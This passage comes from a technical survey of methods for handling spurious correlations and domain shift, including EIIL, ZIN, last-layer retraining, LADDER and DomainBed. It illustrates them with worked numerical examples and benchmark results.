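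EIIL and HRM can still succeed because they add assumptions about which of the possible worlds is the real one. EIIL assumes that the reference model has learned mainly unstable features. HRM assumes that the relation to Y differs more between clusters for unstable features than for stable ones.

### When the reference model has learned the stable feature

To test EIIL's assumption, Lin and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST that follows world B. In this version, color is the stable feature and the link between shape and label changes. The table compares the results on the two versions.

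| Method | Standard version: training | Test | Color stable: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

ERM learns mainly color in both versions, because color is the better predictor in training. EIIL then separates the images whose color matches the label from those whose color doesn't. This makes color look completely unstable, even in the version where it is the stable feature. Shape matches the label equally often in both groups, so the invariant learner relies on shape, which in that version fails in the test environment.

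Creager and colleagues had found the same weakness by varying the share of labels they flipped at random in the standard version. With more than 20% flipped, color predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, ERM learned shape and generalized well, while EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when they gave it a reference model that used only color.

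Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since EIIL scored 72.5% when it succeeded and 74.0% when it failed. The reference model's accuracy under a shift is more informative. ERM's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 14.5% in the standard version, but only from 86.3% to 80.1% when color was stable. Creager and colleagues suggest collecting validation data with the kind of shift the analyst expects, and using a reference model that does much worse there than in training. If it does about as well there, its mistakes may be mostly noise, and splitting the data by them could remove the features that work.

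An analyst without such data can still inspect the inferred groups. If one group contains mostly birds on unusual backgrounds, the split is probably useful, because the background shouldn't affect the label. If it instead contains mostly birds with unusual bodies or beaks, the invariant learner may discard the features that identify the species.

### Using a recorded time or place

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, infers the environments from extra information Z, such as the date or location of each case. A function ρ(Z) assigns each case to K environments, usually with fractional weights. Training then solves

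min over Φ and w, max over ρ and w₁, …, w_K, of R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)],

where R is the average loss, Rₖ is the part of it that comes from inferred environment k, and wₖ is a final step fitted to that environment alone. The bracket measures how much environment k would gain from having its own final step. ZIN looks for the split with the largest total gain and for a representation that keeps this gain small.

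Two conditions on Z make the stable features identifiable, given some technical assumptions:

- Once the stable features are known, no split based on Z helps to predict Y any further.
- For every unstable feature, some split based on Z changes its relation to Y.

ZIN can discard stable features if the first condition fails, and keep unstable ones if the second fails. In the two-feature example, the year of admission would satisfy both conditions if doctors' follow-up habits changed over time but the relation of severity to the risk score didn't. It would violate the first condition if a new treatment also made patients with the same risk score less ill. The ward doctors sent a patient to would also violate the first condition, because severity influences their choice. More generally, Z can't be a direct cause or effect of Y. The analyst has to justify this from knowledge of how the data arose.

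The first condition also fails if the method can freely assign each case to an environment using its features and outcome, as EIIL does. Such a split can make any feature look unstable, although EIIL's split happened to leave shape stable on the standard digits.

In a simulation where a spurious correlation weakened over time, ZIN's lowest accuracy over four test environments was 85.4%, almost the same as IRM's with the true split (85.5%). ERM's was 57.3%, HRM's 50.0% and EIIL's 16.8%. In a test on house prices, the training data covered houses built up to 1950, the test data covered newer ones, and Z was the year of construction. ZIN's largest squared error was 0.48, against 0.57 for HRM and 0.67 for ERM.

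Two other tests show how much the choice of Z matters. The first was to detect smiles in photographs where smiling was linked to gender, and most of the methods weren't given gender labels. With one recorded attribute as Z, ZIN's worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven attributes, including youth and eyeglasses, its worst accuracy rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. The second was to identify land cover in Africa after training on the other continents. ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as Z but 62.5% with climate, which helps to predict land cover and so violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without any extra information, so its assumption probably held there.

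Even if the environments provide enough information to identify the stable features, finding those features may take too much computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct multi-environment problems where an exhaustive search finds the stable features from a moderate sample. They show that no fast algorithm can do the same if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. They also find that, for one kind of shift, the sample needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ, so halving γ quadruples the sample needed. This is a reason to prefer splits whose environments differ strongly, provided that the stable features remain stable across them.

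### Creating environments or starting from stable features

Some recent methods avoid splitting the data. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by transforming the training cases, for example by rotating digits. The analyst chooses a family of transformations, and the method learns how often to use each one while training the model with IRM, V-REx, Group DRO or a similar objective. It chooses the mix of transformations that makes its overall objective small, whereas EIIL and ZIN look for the split that is hardest for a model. A penalty for moving away from a starting mix keeps the method from simply choosing easy transformations.

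The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the transformations leave the relevant relation to the label unchanged. Randomizing the background of bird photographs, for instance, assumes that the background is irrelevant. Matymov and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, rotated digits and Waterbirds, and report better worst-case accuracy than the versions with fixed environments. They also prove a bound for new mixes of the same transformations. For a loss between 0 and 1, a new mix at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 from the learned one raises the expected loss by at most 0.1. The bound doesn't cover changes that the transformations can't produce.

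Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, outline anatomical structures in three-dimensional scans whose sources are unlabelled. Their method, MaskGen, starts with a fixed network, trained on synthetic images, whose features vary little between scanners and types of scan. A second network receives both these features and the original image, and some of its inputs are hidden at random during training so that it can't rely on the image alone. They add the assumption that the relation between the fixed network's features and the correct outline is the same everywhere.

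The tests covered six datasets with changes such as a new hospital, type of scan or stage of disease. Ordinary training scored 83.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outline on prostate scans from new sites, but only 24.6 in one test with a new type of scan. A method that heavily varies the training images raised these scores to 84.1 and 37.6. Diaz and colleagues report strong gains for MaskGen across the tests. They also found that training on the stable features alone did no better than training on heavily varied images.

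Their theory gives weaker support for adding the image. It shows that the best predictor within each environment benefits from the image, but that predictor can differ between environments. The theory also shows that hiding inputs forces the model to use the stable features, but it doesn't show that this stops the model from relying on unstable ones. In the two-feature example, suppose a linear model is trained at a = 1 and sees both features, only S, or only V, a third of the time each, with hidden features set to 0. It fits 0.73S + 0.55V, which has an error of 3.36 at a = −1, only slightly below the ERM fit's 3.5.

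## Broader training data and adjustment to the new environment

Invariance methods search for one prediction rule that holds in every training environment. An analyst can instead train on data varied enough to weaken unstable relations, or let the rule change between environments.

### Why variety can help when size doesn't

Suppose the training data pool a great many hospitals, among which a has mean m and standard deviation σ. ERM then gives V the weight

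c = m/(1 + m² + 2σ²)

and S the weight 1 − cm.

| Training hospitals | ERM fit | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a = 1 | 0.50S + 0.50V | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.75S + 0.25V | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.90S + 0.10V | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| Mean 0 | S | 1 | 1 |

The formula for V's weight doesn't include the number of patients, so even a billion records from hospitals with a = 1 leave the weight at 0.5. Training on hospitals with widely different values of a reduces the weight, but it reaches zero only if a averages zero. Reducing the weight also increases the error at a = 1.

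The same reasoning applies to photographs. If nearly all pictures of cows on the web show grass, collecting ten times as many from the same websites keeps the link between cows and grass. Adding pictures of cows on beaches and in barns weakens it.

Broad data can also give a network more features to use. A developer first trains a large network on broad data (pretraining), and an analyst then fits it to a particular task with far fewer labelled cases (fine-tuning). The pretrained network may already compute S accurately, but fine-tuning still determines how much weight V gets.

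### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network usually computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether networks that rely on spurious features fail to learn the stable ones or learn them but give them too little weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

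| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without images of waterbirds on land could recognize the birds once the misleading background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the trained network's last layer, fitting the new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are about as high as with Group DRO, but the method needs group labels only for the small balanced dataset.

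One of their tests used a safety classifier that labels online comments as toxic or neutral. After ordinary training, it was 92.1% accurate on average but only 55.6% accurate in the worst of 16 groups, each defined by the correct label and the people mentioned, such as women or Muslims. The filter could therefore be much less accurate than average on a website where comments from the worst group are common. Retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.1% and lowered the average to 87.2%. None of the other methods compared did better on the worst group, so reweighting the features may not be enough for this task.

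The method also fails if the network never learned the stable feature. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could still identify the vehicle accurately. It could not do so reliably when the digit matched the label in every image, because the digit was much easier to learn than the vehicle.

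Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about entirely new environments. They trained networks on several domains with ERM, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted that layer to labelled data from the training domains and the new one together. Domain generalization does not allow the use of labels from the new domain, but using them here showed how much useful information the features contained. Accuracy was 10% to 15% above the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained entirely on all the domains. The same procedure did not work well on features from pretraining alone, so ordinary training on the task had added something necessary.

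In the two-feature example, these results correspond to a network that computes S and V correctly and needs only new weights on them. Refitting the weights at a hospital with a = 0 gives S, and refitting them at one with a = −1 gives 0.5S − 0.5V. The analyst still needs labelled cases in which the spurious correlation is absent or different.

### Spurious correlations in current vision-language models

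The networks in those experiments were small by current standards. Models such as CLIP learn from millions or billions of captioned images, and classify a picture by choosing which of several descriptions fits it best. They can do this without further training for the specific task, so they are a good test of how much broad training data helps on its own.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models. In CelebA, hair color is correlated with gender. In UrbanCars, pictures of city and country cars contain two misleading cues, a city or country background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 would mean that larger models, or models with more training data, always did better.

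| | Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. The task has only two possible answers, so the second model did worse than random guessing on its worst group.

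Sarridis and colleagues isolated the effect of model size with 26 comparisons in which only size changed. Enlarging the model lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, but accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. These mixed results are stronger evidence of no consistent effect than of harm. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both suited the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading.

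Part of the correlation with data size may come from models that could barely do the task. The smallest datasets produced such models, including one group that averaged 3.8% on ImageNet.

Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful selection of the training data. That figure comes from comparing models trained on one curated dataset (78.7% on average) with models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size (54.1%), but the two groups of models also differ in design. A closer comparison uses a pool of about a billion images and a filtered dataset of the same size from the same source. Models trained on either one averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered data did much better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). Filtering can remove poor captions without changing which objects appear together.

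Models that answer questions about pictures also rely on context. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model reported an object that wasn't there. The model did so for 61.2% of images that showed only the object's typical background and 64.8% of images from which the object had been edited out. Additional training to unlearn the link between object and context cut these rates to between 12% and 23%.

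A remedy is more useful if it also works for correlations that the analyst hasn't thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 spurious patterns in questions about real images and tested 15 models on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved accuracy on patterns that the examples didn't contain but lowered overall performance. The first table shows the same kind of trade-off, where a smaller weight on V raises the error at a = 1.

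Newer models aren't necessarily less affected by changes of context. In *Causal-HalBench* (2025), such changes misled nearly all the models, and closed commercial models were not significantly better overall than open ones. The paper suggests that larger training sets have made some recent models more susceptible, and names Qwen2.5-VL as an example. The evidence is mixed, because the 7-billion-parameter version was the least affected model on one of the paper's measures.

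### Language models and sentence patterns

Pretraining on broad data doesn't protect a model from a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues showed this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) with OLMo-2, a family of language models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They fine-tuned the models on 21,606 examples of facts, such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern, so the pattern predicted the type of answer.

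The models gave the right answer 92% to 94% of the time when a fact appeared in its usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% of the time when it appeared in the pattern used for another type of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy. When antonyms replaced key words in the usual pattern, all the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, which suggests they followed the grammar more than the meaning. The link between pattern and type of fact was perfect in this experiment, which is rare in real fine-tuning data.

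The evidence for commercial models is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy with reworded instructions was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues didn't know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails on some instructions for any reason would also do worse on close rewordings of them, so the gap doesn't establish that grammar is the cause.

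Spurious correlations can also prevent detectors from catching a model's errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on synthetic data and found that stronger spurious correlations led the models to give false answers with high confidence. Existing detectors, including ones that use the model's internal state, failed to identify these answers. The paper reports that spurious correlations weaken detection for larger models too, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

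### A rule that depends on the environment

Broader data may improve a single rule, but sometimes no single rule is best everywhere. In the two-feature example, the best predictor at a given hospital is

(S + aV)/(1 + a²), with an error of 1/(1 + a²).

This error is at most 1, the error from using S alone. An analyst who knew a would therefore use V at every hospital where a isn't zero, and give it a negative weight where a is negative.

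If V = aY + η holds everywhere, a regression of V on S has slope a, so unlabelled records are enough to estimate a. At a hospital with a = −1, an estimate from 20 patients would typically be off by about 0.3, which raises the prediction error only from 0.5 to about 0.52.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed a general version of this idea in 2011, later called marginal transfer learning. The predictor f(P_X, x) takes both an individual case x and the distribution P_X of features in that case's environment. Training uses labelled data from many environments to learn how the best rule changes with P_X. For example, the analyst could use data from hospitals with a = 0.5, 1 and 2 to learn how the best weights depend on the slope of V on S. Each hospital provides only one example of that relation, however many patients it has.

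### LADDER

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use the style of the images in a new environment to decide which training environments it most resembles. Their method, LADDER, works as follows:

1. Train one network to extract content that predicts the label, and another to extract style, meaning whatever distinguishes one training environment from another.
2. Freeze both networks and fit a separate classifier to the content in each training environment.
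3. Collect unlabelled images from the new environment, and measure the distance dₑ between their distribution of styles and that of each training environment e.
4. Keep the K nearest environments, give each a weight proportional to exp(−dₑ/τ), and average their classifiers' scores with those weights.

The number τ controls how strongly the method favors the nearest environments. With τ = 1 and two environments at distances of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Style affects only these weights, which is meant to keep the classifiers from using style as a shortcut to the label.

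The method assumes that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules, and it needs a training environment close to the new one. Jiang and colleagues prove an error bound that includes the term (K/E)^(1/d), where E is the number of training environments and d is the number of ways in which style can vary. Halving this term with K fixed takes twice as many environments if d = 1, but 32 times as many if d = 5.

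LADDER was tested on satellite images from new years, where the task is to identify how people use the land, and on animal photographs from cameras in new locations. The table gives test accuracy. ARM-CML is an earlier method that also uses unlabelled data from the new environment.

| Method | Land use | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 54.1% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% |
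| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% |

On land use, most of the gain came from averaging separate classifiers, which needs no information about the new environment. Choosing the weights by style added only about half a point there, but 17 points on the animal photographs, probably because backgrounds and species vary much more between camera locations than satellite images vary between years.

LADDER's gain on animals seems to come mostly from common species. Its macro F1, which counts every species equally, was 11.6 out of 100, barely more than ERM's 11.2 and less than ARM-CML's 14.7. Accuracy on land use in the worst region was 31.5% for LADDER and 30.7% for ERM, a difference smaller than the variation between ERM's training runs.

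### What the analyst must observe, and when adjustment does harm

Adjustment requires a set of unlabelled cases that the analyst knows come from the same environment. In the animal test, LADDER used the identity of each camera to group the new images. A doctor who enters one patient's data into an online calculator provides only a single case. If the analyst mistakenly pools equal numbers of patients from hospitals with a = 1 and a = −1, the slope of V on S is zero, so the adjusted predictor is S and the adjustment doesn't improve prediction.

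Estimating a complicated adjustment takes more cases than estimating the slope in the two-feature example. LADDER's error bound includes a term for estimating the new environment's style. If the style network outputs ten numbers per image, halving that term takes about 1,000 times as many images.

A larger sample doesn't help if the same features fit different rules. As explained earlier, a covariance of −1 between S and V at the new hospital could mean either that doctors' habits have reversed (V = −Y + η) or that Y still has the same relation to S and V. The table gives the error in each case.

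| Predictor | If V = −Y + η | If Y given S and V is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted: 0.5S + 0.5V | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Adjusted: 0.5S − 0.5V | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| S | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5S | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Adjusting for the wrong reason is exactly as harmful as not adjusting. An analyst who can't tell the two cases apart could use 0.5S, which has the lowest worst-case error of any linear predictor here.

Even a common, simple adjustment like subtracting each feature's average can make predictions worse. Suppose a stays at 1, but doctors at a new hospital order 4 extra units of follow-up for everyone. The error of 0.5S + 0.5V rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and subtracting the averages brings it back to 0.5. If the new hospital instead has sicker patients, whose risk scores average 2 higher, the unadjusted predictor still has an error of 0.5. Subtracting the averages would remove this difference in risk and raise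 the error to 4.5.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had a similar problem with their method, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE). DARE rescales the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance in every domain, then fits a single last layer across all the training domains. Using an estimate of the new domain's average features made accuracy substantially worse, because those averages varied a lot between domains and the estimates were usually inaccurate. The researchers therefore train the last layer to favor no label when given any training domain's average features, hoping the same will hold for the new domain's average.

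LADDER is also limited to averaging the classifiers it has already fitted. With training hospitals at a = 0.5, 1 and 2, every fitted predictor gives V a positive weight, so no average of them can have the negative weight needed at a = −1. The predictor from the nearest hospital, 0.8S + 0.4V, has an error of 2.48 there. A method that learned how the weights depend on a could reach an error of 0.5, but only if that relationship still held so far outside the training range.

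### What each approach needs

The last column assumes that each approach has what it needs and that its assumptions hold.

| Approach | Training data | Labels besides the outcome | From the new environment | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training data | Many sources among which unstable relations vary | None | Nothing | 1.26 if a has mean 1 and standard deviation 2 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | A network with good features, and a small balanced set | Groups, for the balanced set | Nothing | 1 |
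| Retraining the last layer on the new environment | A network with good features | None | Labelled cases | 0.5 |
| Invariance | Several environments that differ in the relevant ways | The environment of each case | Nothing | 1 |
| Adjustment | Many environments, some of them similar to the new one | The environment of each case | A set of unlabelled cases | 0.5 |

A few labelled cases from the new hospital would show which column of the earlier table applies. Without them, adjustment makes sense when the analyst knows why the features have changed, for example from the new hospital's written policy on follow-up. If the analyst knows only that S is stable, using S alone is safer. Broad data are most useful when nobody can list the unstable features in advance, as with photographs, but the analyst should check that the sources differ in how those features relate to the outcome.

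## Choosing between models and testing the result

Every training method has settings that the analyst must choose, such as the weight of IRM's penalty or when to stop training. On Colored MNIST, IRM seemed to solve the task or fail it depending on how researchers chose these settings. An analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing among candidate models, and then a test on data not used to make that choice.

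### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They compare three rules:

- **Validation data from the training environments.** The analyst sets aside some cases from each training environment, pools them, and picks the model that does best on them. This presupposes that future cases resemble the training cases.
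- **Leaving one environment out.** For each group of settings, the analyst trains once without each environment and scores the model on the missing one. The settings with the best average score win, and the analyst retrains with them on all the environments. This presupposes that future environments come from the same population as the training ones.
- **Validation data from the target.** The analyst picks the model that does best on labelled cases from the new environment. Domain generalization rules out such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use this rule only for comparison, and allow each method just 20 looks at the target.

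Suppose the training hospitals have a = 1 and a = 2, and the analyst must choose between ERM on both features and S alone. When the analyst leaves out the a = 2 hospital, ERM fits 0.5S + 0.5V, which has an error of 0.5 there. When the analyst leaves out the a = 1 hospital, ERM fits 0.2S + 0.4V, which has an error of 0.68 there. S alone has an error of 1 at both hospitals, so the analyst chooses ERM and retrains it on both, which gives 0.4S + 0.4V. The table shows what each rule would choose if the new hospital had a = −1.

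| Selection rule | Validation error of ERM | Validation error of S alone | Choice | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the training hospitals | 0.40 | 1 | ERM | 3.12 |
| Leaving one hospital out | 0.59 | 1 | ERM | 3.12 |
| Data from the target | 3.12 | 1 | S alone | 1 |

V predicts well at both training hospitals, so no split of their records can show that a model relying on V could fail elsewhere. Held-out environments test only the kinds of shift they contain. If a third training hospital had a = −1, ERM's average error on the hospital left out would rise to 1.65, and the analyst would choose S.

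Average error can still favor ERM when one environment is reversed. With ten hospitals at a = 1 and one at a = −1, ERM's average error on the hospital left out is 0.82, again lower than S's. Comparing the largest errors instead (3.5 for ERM and 1 for S) would favor S.

Neural networks have the same problem. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high accuracy on validation data from the training environments often did badly in the test environment, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation data.

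### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, because researchers had been comparing methods using different networks, data and selection rules. Its first version covered nine methods, including ERM, IRM and Group DRO, and seven image datasets with several environments each. They held out one environment at a time, tried 20 random settings per method and applied all three selection rules. They repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 neural networks in total.

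The table gives accuracy in the hidden environments. CORAL and MMD are methods for giving the network's features the same distribution in every environment.

| Selection rule | Average over seven datasets: ERM | IRM | Best method | Colored MNIST: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
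| Data from the target | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. IRM's small lead when models are selected using target data comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

The low averages for selecting models by leaving one environment out also come mostly from Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. Holding one out for the final test and another for selection leaves only one for training, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with.

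On four datasets, ERM also beat the best earlier published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They credit a larger network, stronger augmentation of the training images and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might gain from the same techniques. A later version of DomainBed covered 14 methods and, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), showed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation.

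The other methods may still be useful despite the DomainBed results. Twenty hyperparameter settings may be too few to tune a method with an extra penalty. DomainBed also used the environments as the groups for Group DRO, which had succeeded on Waterbirds with groups defined by both bird and background. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the usual definition of the problem ignores pretrained weights. A network pretrained on millions of photographs has already learned from images like those in the PACS photo environment, even if the analyst excludes that environment from later training.

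### Later comparisons

WILDS, from 2021, extended such tests to ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including satellite images, tissue slides from different hospitals and online comments. Methods that had excelled on synthetic tasks lost much of their accuracy on these datasets. TableShift, from 2023, is a similar benchmark for tabular data. It supplied most of the tasks on which Nastl and Hardt found that using all features worked best.

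Recent comparisons suggest that the advantage of specialized methods depends on the kind of shift and the amount of data. In a 2026 study of whether spurious correlations can always be removed, Zhou and colleagues trained models on a version of Colored MNIST at two sample sizes. They used a model given only gray images as the standard.

| Training images | Gray images only | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
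| 500 | 82.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 points to 1 as the sample grew. This version must be easier than the original, where random label changes limit a stable model to 75% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues expect specialized methods to help most when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as color does here, and less when the shifts are subtler, as in many DomainBed datasets.

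*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, holding out one whole dataset at a time. A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B lost about 8.4 points under this shift. Seven remedies, including reweighting and training for features that don't identify the dataset, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest gain was on a different model, Gemma-3-27B. Removing the internal directions that identified a dataset lowered accuracy the most, probably because the same directions helped to identify malicious prompts. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, so other settings might do better.

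Newer benchmarks also vary factors other than the training method. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* introduces a benchmark for models that combine several types of input. It covers nine methods and six datasets, and tests performance when inputs are corrupted or one type is missing.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) helps explain ERM's strong results. The study compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors to large neural networks. It trained them on the same data and plotted each model's accuracy on fresh cases from the training environment against its accuracy in a new environment. On many datasets, the points lay close to a rising straight line.

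The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2, which spreads out accuracies near 100%. For satellite images from later years, with each model scored in its worst region, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in transformed accuracy. For animal photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88.1% among pretrained networks but only 53.6% among those trained from scratch.

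Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line relating accuracy in the original environment to accuracy in the new one, without changing the line. Where this holds, accuracy still falls in the new environment, but the ranking of models stays much the same, so an analyst can choose the model that does best on ordinary validation data.

Camelyon17, a WILDS task of detecting tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital, was an exception. Networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. Pretraining didn't strengthen the pattern, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

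The two-feature example shows when to expect a line. The table gives the errors of four predictors, including the ERM fit with both weights halved, which represents a weaker model of the same kind.

| Predictor | a = 1 (training) | a = 1.5 | a = 0 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5S + 0.5V | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.75S + 0.25V | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| 0.25S + 0.25V | 0.88 | 0.59 | 1.63 | 2.63 |
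| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a = 1.5, the four predictors rank in the same order as in training. At a = −1, the best and worst predictors in training swap ranks.

At a = 0, the pattern depends on which predictors the analyst compares. The ERM fit beats its weaker version both in training and at a = 0, so comparing only those two suggests that training error is a good guide. S would do better than either, but a comparison without S would not show this. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where higher accuracy in training environments went with lower accuracy in new ones. They warn that studies that select models by their accuracy in training environments will miss the best models in such cases.

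### Benchmarks without the harmful shift

If models rely on spurious correlations, those that exploit them more fully should do better in training and worse elsewhere, so it is surprising when accuracy in both rises together. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most benchmarks lack the shifts they are meant to test. The paper calls a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well in its test environment.

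Researchers have derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes one such condition in words. The non-causal correlations must reverse in the test environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. On benchmarks that meet this condition, models' accuracies in the training and test environments don't have a strong positive linear correlation.

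In the two-feature example, the ERM fit, which relies on V, would still beat S at a test hospital with a = 0.5, even though V's relation to Y is only half as strong there as in training. It would do worse than S only at a hospital where a is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62.

Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked showed a rising line, so they count them as misspecified. Other results help to sort particular datasets:

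- **Likely to fail the condition:** the satellite images and the animal photographs from WILDS, given the lines that Miller and colleagues found. PACS and Terra Incognita, another set of animal photographs, also show strong positive correlations (0.81 and 0.89).
- **Meet it by construction:** Colored MNIST with the reversed test environment, and Waterbirds when the score covers only birds on misleading backgrounds.
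- **Unclear:** Camelyon17, where new-hospital accuracy varies widely among models with the same training accuracy.

A benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good test of spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the line slope downward. A line among similar models is also weak evidence that a shift is harmless, as the column for a = 0 shows. The comparison should include some models that rely on different features.

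### Failures hidden in the average

A spurious correlation may still help on some cases in a test environment and hurt on others. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to look for the cases where it hurts. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test cases each one got right. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse, and checked each subset on models not used in the search.

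The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test cases | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
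| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset. It stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero among the most frequently misclassified cases. The result also held when the search and the check used different model architectures, though its strength changed.

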